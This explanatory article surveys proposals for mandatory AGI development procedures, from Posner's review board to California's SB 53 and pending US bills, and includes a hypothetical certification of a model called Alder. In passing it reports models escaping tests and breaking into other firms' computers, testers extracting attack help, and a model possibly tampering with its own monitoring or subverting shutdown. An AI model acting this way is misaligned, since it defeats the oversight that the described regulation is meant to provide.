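# Mandatory development procedures for AGI: the proposals and whether they could be enforced

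## What a mandatory development procedure is and where the idea came from

A mandatory development procedure for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a series of steps that a developer must legally complete before training an AI system, using it internally or releasing it. The steps usually combine testing, documentation and approval. AGI means AI that performs at or above human level across a wide range of tasks, including new ones. Legislators rarely use that term in laws and instead regulate "frontier models", which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. They do so partly because regulators can identify such models, while there is no agreed test for AGI.

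A mandatory procedure applies during development, whereas under ordinary liability law, courts award damages after someone has been harmed. People who want procedures for AGI fear harms too large for any company to pay for, so they want the law to apply while the developer can still change its plans.

### The stages of building a frontier model

Work starts with planning, when the developer chooses a design, gathers data, reserves space in data centres and decides how much training compute to use, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A law can require the developer to register the training run with the state at this stage, or to write a risk assessment before the run begins. Stopping a project costs least at this point, but no model exists yet, so any judgement about danger has to rest on earlier models and the size of the run. Many proposals therefore use a compute threshold, an amount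 of training compute above which a rule applies.

The next stage is large-scale training, in which thousands of chips run for weeks or months while the model learns to predict text and other data. This produces the model weights, a very long list of numbers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so from this stage on, a rule can require developers to protect them from theft. It can also require developers to test partly trained versions and pause training if the tests reveal something dangerous.

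The raw model is not yet very useful to customers, so the developer trains it further with human ratings, worked examples and automatically graded tasks to make it follow instructions, operate tools and refuse some requests. This stage is difficult for lawmakers because it can add a good deal of ability for a fraction of the original compute, and because developers repeat it on models already in service. A rule that covers only new models will miss some of these changes.

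Developers test a model throughout the process, but they do most of the testing before release. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Developers also hire "red teams", people who try to provoke harmful behaviour, and sometimes outside auditors. They may assemble the results into a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The pre-release stage is the natural place for a checkpoint because there is now a finished model to examine.

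Companies often use new models for their own coding and research before releasing them, and a law that takes effect only at release does not cover this internal deployment. At release, the developer can sell access through its own servers, where it can monitor use and withdraw the model, or it can publish the weights, after which nobody can recall them. Rules for this stage can require a gradual rollout, restrictions on users, continued testing and accident reports.

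### Five kinds of rule

At each of these points, the law can require different things. It can prescribe the steps themselves, like pasteurisation rules that require dairies to hold milk at 72 °C for 15 seconds. Such a rule is easy to follow and check, but somebody has to know in advance which steps work, and nobody knows this for AGI.

The law can instead require a result and leave the method open. Vehicle emission standards, for example, cap the pollutants that leave the exhaust and let the manufacturer design the engine. This approach suits a field where methods change quickly, but it needs a trustworthy way to measure the result.

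When a regulator can specify neither the steps nor the result, it can require a company to write, follow and document its own safety plan. This is called management-based regulation. American seafood processors, for example, must analyse the hazards in their own plants, write down how they will control them, and keep records for inspectors. The company knows its operation best, but it also has an interest in writing a lenient plan.

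Under approval regulation, a company needs the regulator's consent before it acts. A drug company, for example, may not sell a new medicine until the regulator has agreed, based on the evidence submitted, that it is safe and effective. If the regulator has doubts or does not respond, the company may not sell the medicine, so the burden of proof falls on the applicant. The equivalent for AI would be a rule that a developer may not train or release a model without the regulator's consent.

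Liability after harm does not require developers to do anything beforehand. The maker of a defective ladder pays the person who falls off it, and the prospect of paying gives other makers a reason to take care. Liability alone is therefore not a development procedure, and this list includes it mainly because opponents of procedures often prefer it. Actual statutes mix these kinds of rules. A law might require developers to write their own plans, prescribe one or two tests that every plan must contain, and add liability for breaches.

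### The early proposals

The idea of requiring official permission for AI research predates frontier models. In 2004 Richard Posner, a US appeals judge and law professor, published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, a book about disasters that could end civilisation. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a literature review, summarises the book's main institutional proposal, a new law requiring scientists in dangerous fields to submit their projects to a federal catastrophic risks assessment board. The board would forbid any project that created an undue risk to human survival. In the terms above, this is approval regulation at the planning stage.

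Posner's list included AI, though not near the top. *Richard Posner on AI Dangers*, a page from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects the relevant passages. Posner thought robots of human and then greater intelligence might arrive in "decades, not centuries", and that slowing technology down may be the right response to risks of this class. But Parson (2007) points out in *The Big One* that Posner set superintelligent machines aside because they would need decades of scientific advance, and examined asteroids, particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism in detail instead.

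The difficulty for the board is deciding what counts as "undue". Posner wanted to use cost-benefit analysis for this, but Parson's review found that he had developed the method thinly and applied it unevenly. Another review of the book, Slate's *Risky Business*, objected that Posner had handed the matter to experts, when people differ over which risks they will bear and only political negotiation can settle those differences. The reviewer also thought few of the book's proposals had any realistic chance of adoption. Both reviews' complaints would apply just as well to an agency that licensed AI models.

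A year after Posner's book, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard called for international regulation to ensure that AGIs would value the long-term well-being of humans. His proposal requires a result, and one that is very hard to inspect, because an inspector can see only what a machine does, not what it values. Sotala and Yampolskiy say that Hibbard did not go into much detail.

The idea of review boards specifically for AI came from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Joshua Fox. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, which first appeared in 2012, Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) argued that AGI research without careful safety design in advance is unethical, and they took their remedy from medicine. Institutional review boards, committees that vet research on human subjects, have overseen university studies since the 1970s. Yampolskiy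 and Fox thought these boards had managed to regulate experiments despite "limited formal enforcement power". Their other precedent was the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, whose 1975 guidelines set containment standards and ruled out certain experiments, such as cloning pathogens. Scientists had largely followed the guidelines since, even though breaking them could have given them a competitive edge.

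An AI board on this model would review each research proposal and decide whether it concerned narrow AI, such as software that sorts mail, or might lead to AGI. Narrow work could go ahead, but work that might lead to AGI would face restrictions, which could be supervision, limits on funding or a complete ban. The board would encourage research on safety measures unless it carried disproportionate risks.

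The sorting step works less well now than when it was proposed. Even in 2015, Sotala and Yampolskiy reported an objection from Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt that no clear division exists between narrow AI and AGI and that attempts to establish one had failed. Frontier models are now general-purpose by definition, so the board would classify every project that matters as restricted and still have to decide what to do with it. Yampolskiy and Fox say little about what an applicant would have to show at that point. They wanted developers to demonstrate safety, preferably by mathematical proof, but conceded that nobody could yet prove that a self-improving system would keep its goals. The medical analogy also fits poorly in practice. A university can cut a researcher off from patients and laboratories, but most frontier models come from companies, which have no such host institution above them.

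Even so, the analogy was still in use in 2019, when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* cited Yampolskiy and Fox among many calls for such boards. The paper recommends a committee modeled on the institutional biosafety committee, which reviews recombinant DNA work, with some features of the committees that oversee research on human subjects and laboratory animals.

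The most detailed proposal came from Grant Wilson, a lawyer at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Wilson's 2013 article, *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, outlined a treaty on bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. If a standing body of scientists, lawyers, officials and civil society representatives found that the available data gave "reasonable grounds for concern" that a risk exceeded the acceptable level, every member state would have to regulate the technology, or even prohibit it until further research had examined the risk. Its developers could continue only if they rebutted the finding. Wilson chose this threshold because, as the article admits, states are unlikely to accept widespread regulation of entirely speculative risks.

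Where research cannot establish the probability of a danger, the experts would determine how to prevent the worst case, and states would have to take those measures wherever the cost was modest. Wilson's AI example is a requirement that any superintelligent system with direct or indirect control over weapons have an approved failsafe. The experts could also require permits, ban technologies outright, demand reports from industry and penalise violators "whether or not their activities cause any harm". Laboratories above a set level of danger would register internationally, give notice of regulated work and open their records to inspectors. Member states could overrule the experts' decisions by a majority or two-thirds vote.

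This is much closer to a working procedure than Posner's board, because it specifies who decides, on what standard, and how a developer can answer. But Wilson was thinking mostly of virus laboratories, and judged that only bioengineering posed an immediate threat, while AI posed a future one. The trigger also depends on what experts believe at the time. Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote at about the same time as Wilson that mainstream academics did not consider AGI a serious threat. A representative panel in those years would probably have found no grounds for concern, so the treaty would not have restricted AI.

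### How specialists judged the idea

Sotala and Yampolskiy thought regulation would be difficult. It would have to be global, since a single country outside the system might be enough to cause a catastrophe, and the record on nuclear disarmament and climate change gave little reason for optimism. Interest groups would lobby, and developers who thought the fears overblown might follow only the letter of the rules. The review also describes the opposing view of the legal scholar John McGinnis, who wanted government to fund safe AGI research and leave development unregulated.

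They weighed this against the many technologies that states have successfully brought under international regulation and the prospect of an AGI arms race, which seemed to them one of the worst possible scenarios. They were "generally supportive of regulation, though the most effective regulatory approach remains unclear", and listed regulation among five promising responses for the medium term. Yampolskiy was judging a field that included a proposal of his own. The argument also relies on how bad a race would be, which is a reason to want some rule but doesn't help in choosing between a board, an agency and a treaty.

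Their worry about developers' attitudes became easier to check once there were large companies openly trying to build AGI. In April and May 2023 Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, sent 92 experts a list of 50 statements about what AGI laboratories should do. Fifty-one replied, about half of them from the laboratories themselves. They scored each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and the average across the whole list was 1.39. Some of the statements map directly onto the stages of development:

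| Stage | What laboratories should do | Share agreeing | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Assess risks before training a powerful model | 94.1% | 1.65 |
| Planning | Register large training runs with a state actor | 78.4% | 1.06 |
| Large-scale training | Pause if sufficiently dangerous capabilities appear | 92.2% | 1.61 |
| Further training | Treat significant updates like new models | 80.4% | 1.14 |
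| Testing | Evaluate models for dangerous capabilities | 98.0% | 1.88 |
| Internal deployment | Treat it like external deployment | 77.8% | 0.97 |
| Release | Notify a state actor beforehand | 72.5% | 0.90 |

Registration with the state had the weakest support of all the statements about development, though nearly four in five respondents agreed with it and under a tenth disagreed. Laboratory staff supported it less than academics did (0.87 against 1.64), and supported notifying the state before release even less (0.55 against 1.45), but with so few respondents neither difference was statistically significant. Schuett and colleagues speculate that people were unsure which state actor the registration statement meant, which they had deliberately left unspecified in the questionnaire.

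These figures are now dated, and they never measured support for a mandate. Every statement in the survey was about what laboratories should do, not what the law should require, and a respondent could favour outside audits while opposing a statute that required them. The abstract wording probably raised agreement, and the sample leaned towards experts the researchers already knew. With those limits, the survey suggests that by 2023 specialists largely accepted the steps themselves but had more doubts about the state's role in them.

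People now hold four positions on mandatory procedures for developing AGI: government approval at each stage, legally binding plans that developers write themselves, a halt until someone can show that AGI is safe, and no mandate at all. They disagree about whether testing can provide the evidence the procedures would need, which projects the rules should cover, whether a government could run the system, whether developers could avoid it by working abroad, and whether states could check each other's compliance.

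## The case for government approval before training and release

Most rules let a company act until an official finds a reason to stop it. Approval regulation for frontier AI would instead require the government's consent before training and again before use. Its advocates therefore have to explain why the ordinary arrangement, which works for products like toasters and accounting software, would fail for frontier AI.

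Supporters of government approval first point out that a developer has its test results, training records and internal history of what went wrong, while officials and the public mostly learn what the company chooses to publish. In a September letter to the US Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations wrote that AI companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models, and that voluntary disclosure covers only what the companies allow (ARI 2026). An approval rule would give companies a strong reason to disclose more, because regulators would reject an application without evidence.

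Developers sometimes don't know what their own models can do, because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go undetected (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, *Frontier AI Regulation*, 2023). A disclosure law can't do much about this, since a company can only disclose what it has found. Requiring evidence of safety before training or release at least forces the company to look for these capabilities. This is probably the stronger half of the argument from knowledge, though it assumes that a company that looks for dangerous capabilities will find them.

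Harm can also begin before release. A thief who copies a model's weights has the model even if the law forbids its sale, and a company that uses an unreleased model to work on its own code gives the model access to its computers. Representative Sara Jacobs made a similar argument for new legislation in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), complaining that AI developers set their own rules even as their models escape from tests and break into other firms' computers. Requiring approval only at release would be too late to prevent either danger, which is why the more complete proposals also require it before training.

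Another argument for approval is that penalties are too weak a deterrent. To use invented figures, suppose a company worth $500 billion is about to release a model with a 1% chance of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $500 billion. But a court can take no more than the company owns, so the company's own expected loss is 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion, and it gains by releasing the model if it expects to earn more than that. Larger fines would not change this, because the company could not pay them. Penalties also cannot undo some kinds of damage. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approval regulation, opens with a smaller example, a liquid medicine that killed more than 100 Americans in 1937 after its maker had tested only its flavour, appearance and fragrance.

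Supporters think competition makes all of this worse. Senator Adam Schiff argued in October 2026 that there is "too much of a collective action problem" for voluntary safeguards to hold, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A company that spends three extra months on testing loses three months to its rivals. If every company must pass the same checkpoint, a careful company loses no time to competitors under the same law.

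*Certified Safe* also gives practical reasons why approval would suit this industry. Developers follow much the same steps in the same order when they build frontier models, so a regulator would know where to put the checkpoints. Few companies can afford the work (the most capable models of 2024 cost over $100 million to train), so there would be few applications. The first reason has held up less well than the second, because developers now keep retraining models that are already in service, and approval works better for a process with a clear end.

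### Licences to develop and licences to deploy

Anderljung and colleagues thought voluntary certification would probably not be enough to make companies follow safety standards. They considered two ways the government could enforce them: it could empower a supervisory authority to find and punish breaches, or it could license "the deployment and potentially the development" of frontier AI. The group included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, who wrote without their employers' endorsement.

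A government could require a licence to deploy a model or a licence to develop one. Under a licence to deploy, a company can train any model it likes and applies once the model is finished, when it has already spent the money and the weights exist. Under a licence to develop, the company applies before the training run, so the regulator must judge the company instead of the model. It would consider how well the company secures its computers, what it expects the model to be able to do, and what it will do if the model turns out to be more capable than expected.

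Whether a licence to develop or a licence to deploy is more suitable depends on the danger it is meant to address. Anderljung and colleagues describe three problems that set frontier models apart. The first is that developers find it hard to stop people misusing a model once it is in broad use, which a licence to deploy addresses directly. The second is that models can spread rapidly, which lets people get around the safeguards. If the spread starts with a theft from the developer's own servers, only conditions attached to development apply early enough. The third is that models can have unexpected capabilities. This is a problem for both licences, because the forecast behind a licence to develop may be wrong and the tests behind a licence to deploy may miss some capabilities.

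The safety standards that Anderljung and colleagues propose divide fairly naturally between a deployment permit and a development permit. A regulator deciding on deployment could use assessments of the model's dangerous capabilities and controllability, together with the findings of outside experts. They describe a range of possible decisions, from unrestricted release, through release with safeguards, to no release. For development, they suggest assessing risks before training, using the best available alignment techniques (methods for getting a model to do what its developers intend) and avoiding large jumps in capability between generations. They called these development practices "nascent" in 2023. The development permit, the stricter of the two, would therefore have relied on the less mature methods, which may explain some of their hesitation about it. They also worried that regulation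 could stifle innovation or fall behind the technology.

### One model through the five phases of *Certified Safe*

*Certified Safe* combines both permits in a single process, based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. The process has five phases: ideation, before training, training, compliance, and post-deployment. In a hypothetical example of how the phases fit together, a developer plans to train a model called Alder using 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The proposal specifies only "some large threshold", so this example uses 10^26, the figure in one of the Senate bills below.

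In the ideation phase, the developer settles on a design and calculates how much compute it needs. Alder's planned total is three times the threshold, so it enters the certification process. Had the developer planned 0.9 × 10^26, it could have gone ahead without seeking approval. Nobody judges at this point whether Alder is dangerous. Yampolskiy and Fox's review board had to read proposals to separate narrow AI from possible AGI. Comparing planned compute with a threshold is faster and easier to defend in court, but it reveals less about risk. *Certified Safe* lists the possible inadequacy of the threshold among its main difficulties.

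Before training, the developer must obtain a Training Authorization. It includes details of the model, a timetable for the run, estimates of how the model's capabilities will progress, and verification that the agreed safety and security measures are in place. Alder's developer forecasts that the model will match its predecessor at finding software flaws about halfway through the run and be moderately better by the end. Inspectors confirm that only a few employees can copy the weights, and the regulator signs the authorization. If it had refused, the developer would have lost its planning costs and its place in the queue for chips, a small loss compared with the price of the run.

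Training then begins, and the regulator monitors it. Meanwhile, the regulator and developer write two documents together. The Certification Basis is the regulator's list of what the developer must show before it can legally deploy the model. The certification plan describes the developer's experiments to meet each requirement. Alder's basis might cover help with biological weapons, help with attacks on infrastructure, and whether the model tampers with its own monitoring when it works unsupervised.

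Writing the list during training allows it to be revised as evidence about the model arrives. *Certified Safe* recommends estimating capabilities at checkpoints, saved versions of a partly trained model, to see how predictable and manageable the training is. At 60% of the run, Alder already finds software flaws better than the finished model was forecast to. The regulator adds a line on cyberattacks, and the developer adds experiments to match. A list fixed before training would have missed this. But by now the developer has used more than half the compute for the run, so it has a strong reason to bargain over the wording of each line, and it knows the model better than the officials do.

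The compliance phase starts when training ends. The developer runs the agreed experiments, and the regulator verifies them and checks the results against the basis. Alder meets every requirement except one. The basis sets a limit of 5 in 500 on how often outside testers can extract usable help with an attack on a power grid, and they succeed 30 times in 500 attempts. The developer therefore may not deploy Alder.

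The developer now has a finished, valuable model on its servers that it is not allowed to sell. It can train Alder further to refuse such requests and present it again, but the extra training might change results that were acceptable before, so a careful regulator would want some of the other experiments repeated. In the meantime, the developer's engineers may be tempted to use Alder for their own work. *Certified Safe* lists this danger, unsanctioned internal deployment, first among its five implementation challenges. It calls for stronger whistleblower protection and research on tracking compute, though neither would physically stop an engineer. A failed application protects the public from Alder as a product, but the risks of theft and internal use that justified early approval are, if anything, greatest in the months after a failure.

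On the second attempt, the testers succeed 3 times in 500 and the other results hold. The regulator then issues a deployment card, which sets the conditions for legally deploying the model, and instructions for continued safety, which set out the safety and security measures required afterwards. Alder's card might limit the model's most powerful cyber functions to vetted customers, and its instructions might require the developer to watch for new ways to get around the model's refusals. These duties make up the post-deployment phase, which has no final certificate to end it.

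The proposal, written in 2024, describes an approval process that a government could adopt after much further work. It makes three recommendations that it describes as urgent: developing better evaluation techniques, starting to specify what makes a model ready for deployment, and improving ways to track and detect the use of compute. It treats progress on all three as a condition for effective approval.

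### The bills in Congress

Legislators have taken up some of this design in three federal proposals. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy announced a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence) in a statement dated 2 December 2026 and carried by Targeted News Service. The same service carried Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act a day later. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the two newer texts with each other and with the FRONTIER Act, which contains no binding federal safety standards. None of the proposals was law as of 4 December 2026.

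| | Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators placed inside companies |
| At what stage | Developer's duties begin with steps towards a training run; the ban covers release only | Before release | Before internal use and before release |
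| Against what standard | None | Regulator's approval; criteria not reported | Standards the government will set |
| Who may block a model | Nobody, on the strength of test results | The government, through a new Commerce Department regulator | Commerce Secretary |
| When duties start | No separate date for developers; testing programme due within 90 days of enactment | No date reported | Emergency orders almost at once, most other duties after 18 months |

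Hawley and Blumenthal's bill requires developers to have their most compute-intensive models tested, but it doesn't require the models to pass. Nobody may deploy a system trained with more than 10^26 operations without participating in the Energy Department's testing programme and handing over materials on request, which can include code, training data and the model weights. A developer that breaks either rule faces a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department must give the developer a formal report identifying the risks it found, and may recommend ways to contain them, but the developer can then release the model whatever the report contains. With Alder's first result, 30 successes in 500, the company would have received an alarming report but could still have sold the model.

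The bill also defines deployment as giving access to a system "outside the custody of the developer". A company could therefore use Alder internally indefinitely without permission for anything. It would still have to cooperate with the government, because the bill covers anyone who has taken steps to initiate a large enough training run. The department would also collect weights from every developer, which would create one more place from which a spy could steal them.

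The bill is useful as preparation for a licensing law, though it would not itself give the government power to stop a model. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on standards, certification and licensing, and would have to update it every year. The programme would also develop options for managing artificial superintelligence, including "potential nationalization", and would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* welcomes the mention of nationalization as a sign that the senators take superintelligence seriously, and the deadline for the plan because it would push Congress to act.

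The MONITOR Act does contain that power. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime in which a developer must have approval before release. Independent verification organisations, which are private and separate from both the government and the developer, would do the testing. Alder's first result would go to a regulator that could refuse approval. Hashim and colleagues add that the bill would in effect write into law what the Trump administration was already doing in 2026, when it restricted access to some new models without a licensing law. Even people who dislike approval requirements might prefer a written procedure to an improvised one. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that in August five Senate Democrats, including Schiff, told the administration that its ad hoc approach was pushing customers towards Chinese models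 and that a rigorous, predictable process "requires a statutory framework".

Of the three, the SAFE AI Act draft is closest to the reasoning that opened this section, because it covers internal use. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal or external deployment. Alder's developer would have to satisfy them before its own engineers could use the model. The draft also makes developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so they would face both an approval requirement and the threat of damages. According to Hashim and colleagues, it does not require a permit for training. Neither newer bill appears to have an equivalent of the Training Authorization, although evaluators inside a company would presumably notice a very large run.

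Hashim and colleagues consider the draft the strongest of the newer bills but acknowledge that its main weakness is timing. If Congress passed it in February 2027, most of its duties would begin in August 2028. From the start, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models, but for the first year and a half the Secretary would lack the standards and routine testing that the rest of the draft is supposed to supply.

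Its prospects are also uncertain. This Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will lapse and need to be reintroduced. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Democrats will control the next Congress and may find some Republican support, but that President Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry and has encouraged companies to police themselves.

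### What happens when the regulator is late

Whether a bill creates approval regulation depends on what happens when the regulator misses its review deadline. A true approval rule makes the developer keep waiting, but the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, lets the developer go ahead.

MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill that would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before first releasing it and before redeploying it after a substantial modification. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the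 model. The agency could therefore block a release, and the clause on modifications addresses retraining after review better than many proposals do. However, the process would work only if the agency could keep up with developers.

OpenAI's legislative blueprint, from June 2026, is even weaker. It requires a federal evaluation before release, but the evaluator cannot block deployment, and developers may release a model if the evaluator misses a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that such a requirement constrains developers only as far as the evaluator's capacity allows.

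These deadlines are defensible because, without one, an understaffed or hostile agency could keep a safe model off the market for years by doing nothing, and the developer would have no decision to appeal. US drug law once had a deadline too. The 1938 statute gave the regulator only 60 days to reject an unsafe medicine. But a deadline makes the public bear the risk of a slow agency, and the reviews most likely to run late are those of unusually capable models, because there is the most to check. Firm supporters of approval would instead want the agency properly funded and the burden left on the applicant.

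Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework released in October 2026 that she has not introduced as a bill, would license AI companies as well as their models, much as governments license banks. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that Congress would have to approve the right of any AI company worth $1 billion or more to operate, and renew that approval every ten years. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release. The framework would give the government power over a developer before any training run begins, but it doesn't define "AI company", and much of it (union seats on boards, a ban on owning both AI systems and infrastructure) concerns corporate power more than dangerous models.

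### Limits on how fast capabilities grow

Under the SAFE AI Act draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require a company to specify "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development, and to keep within them. None of the older designs includes this power in this form. CAISI could also require the company to maintain set levels of "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. They call the draft the first bill to deal directly with recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors that then do the same.

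The reasoning behind this proposal differs from that behind ordinary approval, in which a regulator tests one model at a time and decides whether it is safe enough. If each model helps to build the next within weeks, every model might pass while the whole sequence moves faster than testers can follow. Anderljung and colleagues had already suggested in 2023 that developers avoid large jumps between generations. The draft would let an official order a restriction of that kind.

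It is much less clear how CAISI would measure the rate of growth, because capabilities have no agreed unit like the kilometres per hour used for speed limits. A company could double its score on one test while barely improving on another, and it could choose the test that suited it best when it specified the bound. Limits on inputs look easier to enforce because officials can count chips and training compute, but a developer that found a more efficient method could stay within the limit and still make a large jump in capabilities.

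Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed a simpler rule that would be easy to measure. Under an outline for legislation he published on 30 November 2026, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. The outline, summarised in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, also includes mandatory risk assessments before training or internal deployment, evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access", and government authority to block models deemed unsafe. The head of a leading developer therefore now supports most of the measures an approval system would need. Amodei still rejects a pause, and the wait would give people some time to study a leap in capability before the next one but would not make the leap smaller.

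### What a model would have to show

In Alder's story, the basis allowed 5 successful attacks in 500. That number was invented, and a real regulator would have no source for one, because nobody has established how many successful extractions make a model unsafe or whether such a count is the right measure.

The proposals leave different parts of the approval standard undefined. *Certified Safe* provides for a document setting out the requirements, but says that writing a specific, comprehensive and demonstrable list is an unsolved challenge, as is devising reliable experiments for each item. Anderljung and colleagues write that it is not clear where to draw the line for "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", and that their definition of a frontier model is too imprecise for regulation. Under the SAFE AI Act draft, the government would set standards later, and the Commerce Secretary could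 block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The MONITOR Act makes release depend on approval and establishes who decides, but does not specify what a developer must prove.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill needs no pass mark, since nobody can fail, but its definitions show how hard one would be to write. The Energy Department would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include any loss-of-control scenario, such as a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". Read literally, that includes a chatbot that writes two sentences when its operator asked for one, so the measured likelihood of an incident would be close to 100% for almost any model. Other parts of the definition, such as subverting a shutdown mechanism, are far more serious. A regulator that turned this list into a standard would have to decide how much of each behaviour to tolerate,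 without guidance from the bill.

Supporters can reasonably reply that legislatures often leave technical standards to agencies, because a number in a statute is hard to change when the facts change. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's threshold, for example, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a joint resolution. AI is changing so quickly that a standard in the statute might be out of date before the first application for approval. On this view, Congress should create the power to refuse now and let experts work out the grounds.

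The reply works if experts can work out the grounds, which is disputed for AGI. "Unacceptably dangerous" is no more exact than the "undue" risk that Posner's board was to forbid. Officials would have to withhold consent until a developer proved safety, with no agreement on what counts as proof. Cautious officials would refuse everyone, so the approval requirement would halt development. Officials under pressure to keep the industry moving would accept whatever tests the developer proposed, so the company would end up writing its own rules with government approval.

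## The case for binding developers to safety plans they write themselves

Supporters of management-based regulation want developers to set their own rules in published safety plans and the state to penalise any developer that departs from its plan.

Supporters usually cite the pace of change in AI. When the main federal bill of this kind appeared, Andrew Freedman, who heads a non-profit that campaigns for independent checks on AI, said in a statement from Fathom (2026), "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work." A company that writes its own plan can change a test as soon as it stops being useful, without waiting for Congress to vote.

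Developers also know their systems best, although they could use that knowledge to leave out of the plan any tests that would expose a model's weaknesses.

The third argument, probably the best of them, is that a published plan makes enforcement easier. To win an ordinary negligence case, a state has to prove what a careful developer would have done, and nobody has settled that for frontier AI. With a published plan, the state can use the developer's own promise as the standard. Suppose the developer of Alder, the hypothetical model from the previous section, had promised not to release any model that gave testers usable help with a power-grid attack more than 5 times in 500. If it released Alder after 30 successes, the state could prove its case by comparing the promise with the test result, without having to show that 5 was the right limit.

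### What the enacted laws require

California passed the first such law, SB 53. The final Senate vote was 29 to 8, and the bill was enacted on 29 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). It took effect in January 2026. Its central provision requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety plan, which the statute calls a frontier AI framework (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.12*, 2025).

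The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must describe the developer's safeguards and how the developer reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also cover outside evaluators, protection of unreleased weights, incident response, internal governance, and the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight.

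The statute requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, but sets no standard that the approach must meet. Nobody approves the framework, and no outsider has to audit it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework. In its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature states the modest aim of greater transparency and adds that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care.

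A developer may also redact the published version to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. The developer must explain the nature of each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the redacted text for five years.

Governor Gavin Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York largely copied it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the governor signed it that December after negotiating changes, and the amended version became law on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments brought the act close to California's law, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely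 with California* advises developers to prepare a framework and review it at least once a year. New York's deadline for reporting incidents will be stricter, at 72 hours compared with 15 days in California.

Illinois's SB 315 will require developers to have an annual independent audit of their compliance, which California's law does not. The requirement starts in 2028, according to Tam's *United States*. Penalties in all three states are small for companies of this size. *A view from DC*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, puts the caps at between $1 million and $3 million.

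The European Union's AI Act has a similar design. The Act, which also binds foreign companies that sell there, imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the danger of large-scale harm that comes with the most capable models. Providers must evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The Act contains little detail on how to do this, but a Code of Practice supplies it. A company may sign the Code to show that it complies with the Act, or show this some other way.

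*Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes each measure in the Code's Safety and Security chapter. A signatory must have its framework confirmed at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, and send an unredacted copy within five business days to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It must review the framework every 12 months. For each model, it must identify the systemic risks, work out scenarios, run "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It must also give several independent evaluators free access to the model.

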